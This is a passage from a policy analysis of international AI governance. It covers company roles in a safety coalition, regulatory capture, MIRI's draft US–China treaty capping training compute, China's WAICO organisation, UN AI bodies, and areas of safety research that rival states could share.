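The declaration has no penalties, not even suspension from the group. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power, and points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Without such limits, a company could test a model, disclose that it helps people build weapons, and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. The main consequence of breaking a promise is embarrassment, which matters more to a company that markets itself as careful.

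### Four roles for a company

A company can be an equal signatory (as in the Paris Declaration), an observer, a partner in defence work, or a member of a club that companies run themselves. These roles suit different jobs.

The best argument for letting companies sign as equals is that they control what the agreement covers. Only OpenAI can install a shutdown mechanism in OpenAI's data centres, and a promise from OpenAI is useful when its government won't make one. A company that helped to write a rule may also be more willing to follow it. The disadvantage is that every company must accept the text, which is likely to lead to vague phrases such as "where appropriate".

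Companies can be observers, giving advice while governments keep the vote. Adan and colleagues propose this role in the network of safety institutes, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* favours it for the international AI summits. This keeps decisions with people whom voters can remove, and avoids the awkwardness of companies voting on how strict the institutes' tests should be. However, observers have few duties, and the institutes need Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its advice.

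For secret work, a contract with a company is better than having it sign a declaration or attend as an observer. Zelikow and colleagues propose a public-private partnership for their inner circle's research, in which governments would contribute intelligence and money, and companies would contribute models and engineers. Unlike the Paris Declaration, a contract is enforceable in court, and it can specify which employees see a threat finding, where they work and what the company owes if it breaches security.

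The partnership ties the company to one government, and allies may wonder whose interests it serves. Relations can also go wrong, as they did between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. A coalition that relied on one firm for all its defensive research would have been in trouble then, so it would be wise to work with at least two firms.

The Frontier Model Forum is the main example of a club that companies run themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members have to develop frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

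The Forum's greatest advantage is speed. If someone finds a way past one company's safeguards, its engineers can warn their counterparts at Google within a day, without waiting for a treaty or for diplomats to understand the safeguard. The Forum also includes Google, Meta and Amazon, which the Paris Declaration lacks. But the Forum's members decide whether a company is committed enough to safety, and they have little reason to expel a firm that helps fund the Forum. Competition law also limits how far rivals can agree to slow down together, which is the issue that matters most to many of the Forum's critics, so the Forum can't easily replace a government there.

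A coalition could use all four roles at once. Anthropic, for example, might sign a public declaration, advise the institutes' network as an observer, do secret testing under contract and warn its competitors through the Forum. But the coalition would be wrong to treat signing the Paris Declaration as a qualification for secret testing.

### Tests for a company

Capability is the obvious first test for a company. The Paris signatories evidently did not apply it, since they include a maker of video presenters but not Google. For common rules, passing a capability test should oblige a company to follow them rather than reward it with membership, because the coalition most needs to bind the developers whose models could do the most harm, whether or not it likes them.

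Security against theft matters if the company will hold other members' secrets. A company usually has a strong commercial interest in protecting its own models but less reason to spend money protecting a government's list of unrepaired software flaws. Inspectors would therefore have to check how it stores other members' secrets as well as how it guards its own model weights.

Openness to outside evaluators may be the best single test for admitting a company, because it is hard to fake. A company could qualify by accepting evaluators it did not choose, giving them access to models before internal use, and letting them publish everything except real security secrets. Its right to redact their reports would need a limit, because if the company alone decides what is confidential, the public can't tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

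Nationality is a simple criterion, but it is hard to apply to companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so it would count as British under a test based on location but not under one based on ownership. Enforcement depends on which governments can compel a company to act, and both the British and American governments can probably compel DeepMind.

Companies also change owners. xAI, for instance, is now part of SpaceX. If a member company is sold to a firm outside the coalition, the buyer could acquire everything the company has learned. A coalition should know who its member companies' large shareholders are, and after a change of control it should review the company again before giving it anything more.

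The results are quite different for a frontier developer, a publisher of open-weight models and a chip designer.

| Test | Anthropic | Mistral | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Builds frontier models | Was behind the frontier in 2025, but leads in Europe | Designs most AI chips |
| Security against theft | Vital, because it holds weights worth stealing | Matters before it publishes weights, and for any secrets it receives | Matters mainly for chip designs |
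| Openness to evaluators | Mixed; gives some models to testers but has skipped British ones | Anyone can test the published weights | Inspectors would need sales records more than models |
| Nationality | American | French | American |
| Ownership | Amazon and Google have large stakes | ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 | Publicly traded |

Anthropic is the only one of the three that belongs in secret testing, because defenders need to study frontier models. Its entry should depend on giving allied institutes reliable access to its models, which it failed to do with Mythos 5.1. Passing the capability test by a wide margin should not excuse it from the other tests.

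Mistral belongs in the group that writes common rules. Open-weight publishers know best what happens after a release, and rules that only suited hosted models would miss much of the problem. If France wanted Mistral to see secret threat findings as well, the company would have to meet the same security standard as Anthropic, and publishing weights gives a company little practice at keeping them secret. There would also be a conflict of interest to manage, because a finding about how to strengthen a rival's model would be commercially useful to Mistral.

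Nvidia is the company least suited to work on testing, but the most needed for work on chips. It knows who buys its chips and could add features that help governments locate them. But it earns more when it sells more, so it has a direct interest in loose export controls. Nvidia would probably fit best as an adviser to a suppliers' group, with a legal duty to report suspicious orders and no vote on who may buy.

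### The danger of capture

Capture happens when a body meant to restrain an industry comes to serve it. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hear mostly from the companies, depend on them for information and come to share their view of what is reasonable. Some also hope to work for them. George Osborne, who welcomed the Dumfries House Principles on OpenAI's behalf, was Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016 and now leads OpenAI's work with governments. Such moves are lawful and quite common, but this one gives OpenAI easier access in London than a university safety group has.

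Large companies can also benefit from strict rules. Suppose a required audit costs $20 million per model. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. If only the largest companies advise on the rule, there may be no one to object. The smaller firms in Paris help here, because Domyn and Black Forest Labs have good reason to object to costs that would leave the market to OpenAI.

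The White House accord shows how companies could capture their auditors. Each company works with an auditor, and a committee of the company's own directors evaluates the results. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Trump suggested that about ten people would also watch over the arrangement, and he planned to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation instead.

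The usual reply is that governments can't do this work without the companies, which is true as of 2026. Developers have the models and many of the people who understand how the models fail. A coalition that kept companies at a distance to avoid their influence would have little to test.

A coalition can rely on a company's help without giving it a vote. Bank supervisors get nearly all their data from banks, but banks do not vote on how much capital they must hold. The law lets supervisors demand that data, while AI testers mostly have to ask for what they need. This dependence on companies' goodwill is a larger source of capture than any formal role for companies would be. A law requiring developers to provide models for testing would protect an institute's independence more than excluding companies from its meetings would.

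The nine Paris governments can't pass such a law for California, but they could reduce the danger without American consent. They could choose the evaluators themselves and pay them from a common fund to which companies contribute in proportion to revenue, so that no evaluator depends on a particular client. They could publish every written comment companies make on draft standards. They could also exclude a company from any decision about its own models, and require officials who negotiate with developers to wait a year or two before joining one. OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse some of these terms, but they have already promised to support independent evaluation, and a refusal would show how narrowly they read that promise.

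## Bringing China in: a two-power core and a body open to every state

Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company signed the Paris Declaration. Dario Amodei's coalition of democracies would negotiate with China but not admit it. Two other designs give China a central place. Under one, China and the United States would jointly decide what anyone may build. The other is an organisation that China launched in July 2026 and that any state can join.

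### A council of two

The joint American–Chinese design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its governance team expects that building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

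Members would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and supervise runs above $10^{22}$. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use by then, took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train. To make secret training difficult, members would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ operations.

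The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The council could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, whether or not they were democracies. The team leaves the choice of countries to negotiation, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, would have a better claim under this test than many larger countries. The council could also let selected countries join its discussions and see sensitive information, but not vote.

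MIRI's team wants a small council because every member must agree before it acts. Suppose each member would independently object to a fifth of proposed changes. A council of two would then pass 64% of changes, a council of five 33%, and a council of ten 11%. Real councils won't fit these assumptions exactly, and this council would already include the two members most likely to disagree.

The rules would also need frequent changes. The team cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from $10^{24}$ to about $10^{23}$ within two years to keep stopping equally capable models. To slow this trend, the treaty would restrict research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit for 30 days without waiting for the council.

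A core of the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI computing power. Other members would give up a lot. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre. The technical body would pass everything it learned to those two governments, and France would have no vote.

This design can include Taiwan more easily than most can. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles. It admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. MIRI's team suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, which would avoid asking China to treat Taiwan as a state.

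### Rivals with a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union once Germany invaded it. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. States accept such partners and enormous costs when they think the alternative is destruction. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output.

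MIRI considers nuclear non-proliferation a poorer comparison because it is meant to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while the draft treaty would stop everyone, including superpowers, from creating it. Excluded states would therefore have less reason to complain of a double standard than India had under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they could still complain about the council.

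The wartime comparison also gives reason for caution, because a common enemy can make rivals fight on the same side without making it safe for them to share secrets. The Soviet Union was an American ally when Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave it secrets of the plutonium bomb, and the Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat.

MIRI also accepts that people could object that the threat is unclear, is not external like a hostile army, or cannot be defeated. In one scenario it finds plausible, either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In late 2026, American politics looked some distance from that level of confidence. Even Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, rejected a pause.

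### Getting everyone else to comply

MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Nearly every state would therefore have to follow the treaty's limits, though very few would help set them.

States that joined could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate to disrupting the project. MIRI's team expects most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger. But a government that doubted the danger would see two great powers threatening it over a technology they had already developed further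 than anyone else.

The draft is also dated. It calls for governments to act before AI can do a large part of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. According to Amodei, AI was already helping to build its successors by the summer of 2026. A treaty written now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft provides for, which would make it harder for either country to accept.

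An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), combined a similar ban with a shared laboratory. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world that could develop advanced AI, with the same suggested limit of $10^{24}$ operations for everyone else. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project, and every country could join and share in benefits such as new medicines. But only researchers who passed a strict selection would see the most advanced work.

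That division makes sense because a ban works better with more members, while each extra person inside the laboratory could leak its secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to the plan. MIRI's draft keeps the ban but does not start with a joint laboratory, so there would be no new shared model to steal.

### China's open door

China's own organisation admits members on almost the opposite principle. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include twelve Asian and ten African countries, as well as Russia, Serbia and Belarus in Europe and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*,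 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

Membership is open to any state that accepts the principles in the founding agreement, according to an article from Ludovika, a Hungarian university. The contrast with Western groups is deliberate. After the San Francisco Declaration, China again criticised closed and exclusive circles.

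WAICO now has a charter and members, though it is still unclear who will pay for it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these requires members to share secrets, so admitting every state creates little risk of a leak. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could include the Soviet Union for much the same reason. But these functions would not make a Chinese developer test a model before releasing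 it. China is the host and the only founding member with leading frontier developers, so it will probably have a large influence whatever the voting rules are.

WAICO's members have not necessarily sided with China. Kazakhstan is a founding member, but it also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and American officials announced that it was joining Pax Silica. A government that wants Chinese technology, American investment and some say over safety has good reason to join all three.

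Some European analysts are more worried. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European think tank, calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe because WAICO offers an alternative to rights-based AI governance. But Blablová thinks China's bid for leadership has had little impact so far.

### Fifteen institutions on two scales

A month before the signing, a study titled *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* compared the planned body with fourteen other international AI institutions and agreements. The researchers read each one's public documents and recorded its entry rule. They rated its breadth from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal) and gave it up to two points for its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. They also scored its formal structure out of five, with one point each for a budget, a secretariat, voting rules, a published charter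 and a clear list of members.

To measure purpose, they scored how much each text emphasised various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them:

$$\text{orientation} = (\text{sovereignty} + \text{development} + \text{openness}) - (\text{rights} + \text{safety})$$

The result can range from −2 to +3.

| Institution | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation | Development | Formal structure |
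|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration that preceded it were open to every state and strongly emphasized sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western-led bodies made development a central aim, which gives poorer countries a good reason to consider alternatives, whatever they think of China.

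The scores need some caution. The researchers scored WAICO from its founding statements, which tend to describe a body generously, and compared it with bodies that have detailed legal texts. They chose 15 cases from more than 100 and did not formally test whether other people would score the documents the same way. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team published its data, so anyone who suspects bias can rescore the cases.

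The orientation score is also easy to mistake for a measure of how much an institution cares about safety. A body that strongly emphasised all five principles would score +1, while one that ignored all five would score 0. The entry rule for the institutes' Network is debatable too, because the Network has no written criteria and "shared values" is inferred from who was invited.

The researchers made three predictions about WAICO that readers can begin to check. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, no political condition for entry, and little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group based on democratic values. The first signatures and the published accounts of the agreement fit the first two predictions. The overlap is small, with Brazil and Serbia belonging to both groups. WAICO's score of 1 for formal structure is out of date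 because it has since gained a charter, a secretariat and a list of members. On the same scale it would now get at least 3, level with the Network.

### Membership through the United Nations

The United Nations already gives every state a place in discussions of AI governance, without a new organisation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, and an independent scientific panel of 40 experts. The experts serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. American and Chinese experts can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats, a far smaller share than the two countries have of AI developers.

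Both bodies are useful because they let Chinese, American and Kenyan officials argue from the same evidence, which would help any later negotiation. Neither can inspect a data centre or give a company orders. The study gave both an orientation of 0 because their documents combine development with human rights.

WAICO could support this work or try to steer it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended its launch and said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of its discussions if WAICO produced binding rules. The Tsinghua-led researchers think WAICO is best suited to helping developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. China would then speak for itself at the UN and also help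 shape what dozens of other members say.

### Research that rivals can share

China can join some of the coalition's work without joining all of it. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for safety research that rival states could do together at lower risk. They asked whether joint work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

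| Area | Example | Main concern | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; someone hides a backdoor in the tools | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state pushes standards that favour its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | Higher |
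| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can attack networks | Methods for drawing out a model's abilities help a rival improve its own | Higher |

These judgements cover broad areas, and the risk of a particular project depends on its details. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could safely work together to test whether models produce false or biased content. China could probably have joined the Network's exercise in ten languages, which used open-weight models, without learning anything dangerous. A joint test of models' hacking skills would be riskier. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation, and a low-risk project can still be a waste of time.

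States have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while refusing to give its ally France any help with weapon design. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

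The two governments have cooperated on AI too, though not much. They held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The hotline for AI incidents that Amodei welcomed in November 2026 is a further step. Scientists have cooperated much more. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. A government that separated the two research communities would end this collaboration and lose some of what it knows about Chinese safety work.

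### The case against including China

Espionage is the most obvious objection, and MIRI's team concedes that its proposed inspections could leak sensitive information. A company planning a supervised training run would have to show inspectors all of its code and data. The inspectors could not take away any storage device, and the site would log what they looked at, but an inspector who is a good engineer could still remember a clever method. If the treaty later collapsed, China or the United States could use what its inspectors had learned.

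The two sides can limit what inspections reveal by agreeing beforehand exactly what an inspector may measure. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with approved cameras of limited resolution. An AI inspector might similarly use a device that reports only how much computation a site has done. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by developing such tools in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

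The objection that verification is weak is harder to answer. Suppose China declared all its chips except the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, about 1.5% of the amount Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Running at half speed, the hidden chips could complete a training run at the banned level in less than three days, and one a hundred times larger in about eight months. Inspectors would have to find nearly every large group of chips, and American officials could not be sure that the inspectors had done so. China would have the same worry about the much larger American stock.

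The draft's rules make this worse, because a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours only if the council agrees unanimously. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of itself. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. MIRI's team admits that these methods are better at finding a large data centre than at finding a few researchers working on a better algorithm. The draft would be better if it let either power demand a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent.

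The third worry is that China might use negotiations to slow its rivals while its own developers carried on. That could happen if the United States stopped work as a condition of talking, but the United States does not have to stop first. MIRI's team proposes to begin with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible, before any halt. Washington could keep its export controls during this stage and test whether China allowed the inspections it had promised. If China refused, the United States would have lost some time but would not have given up any chips.

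Excluding China is also risky, because the rest of the world can download Chinese open-weight models whatever a Western core decides. The best areas in which to include China are common rules and methods for verifying compliance, because both depend on its cooperation and reveal comparatively little.
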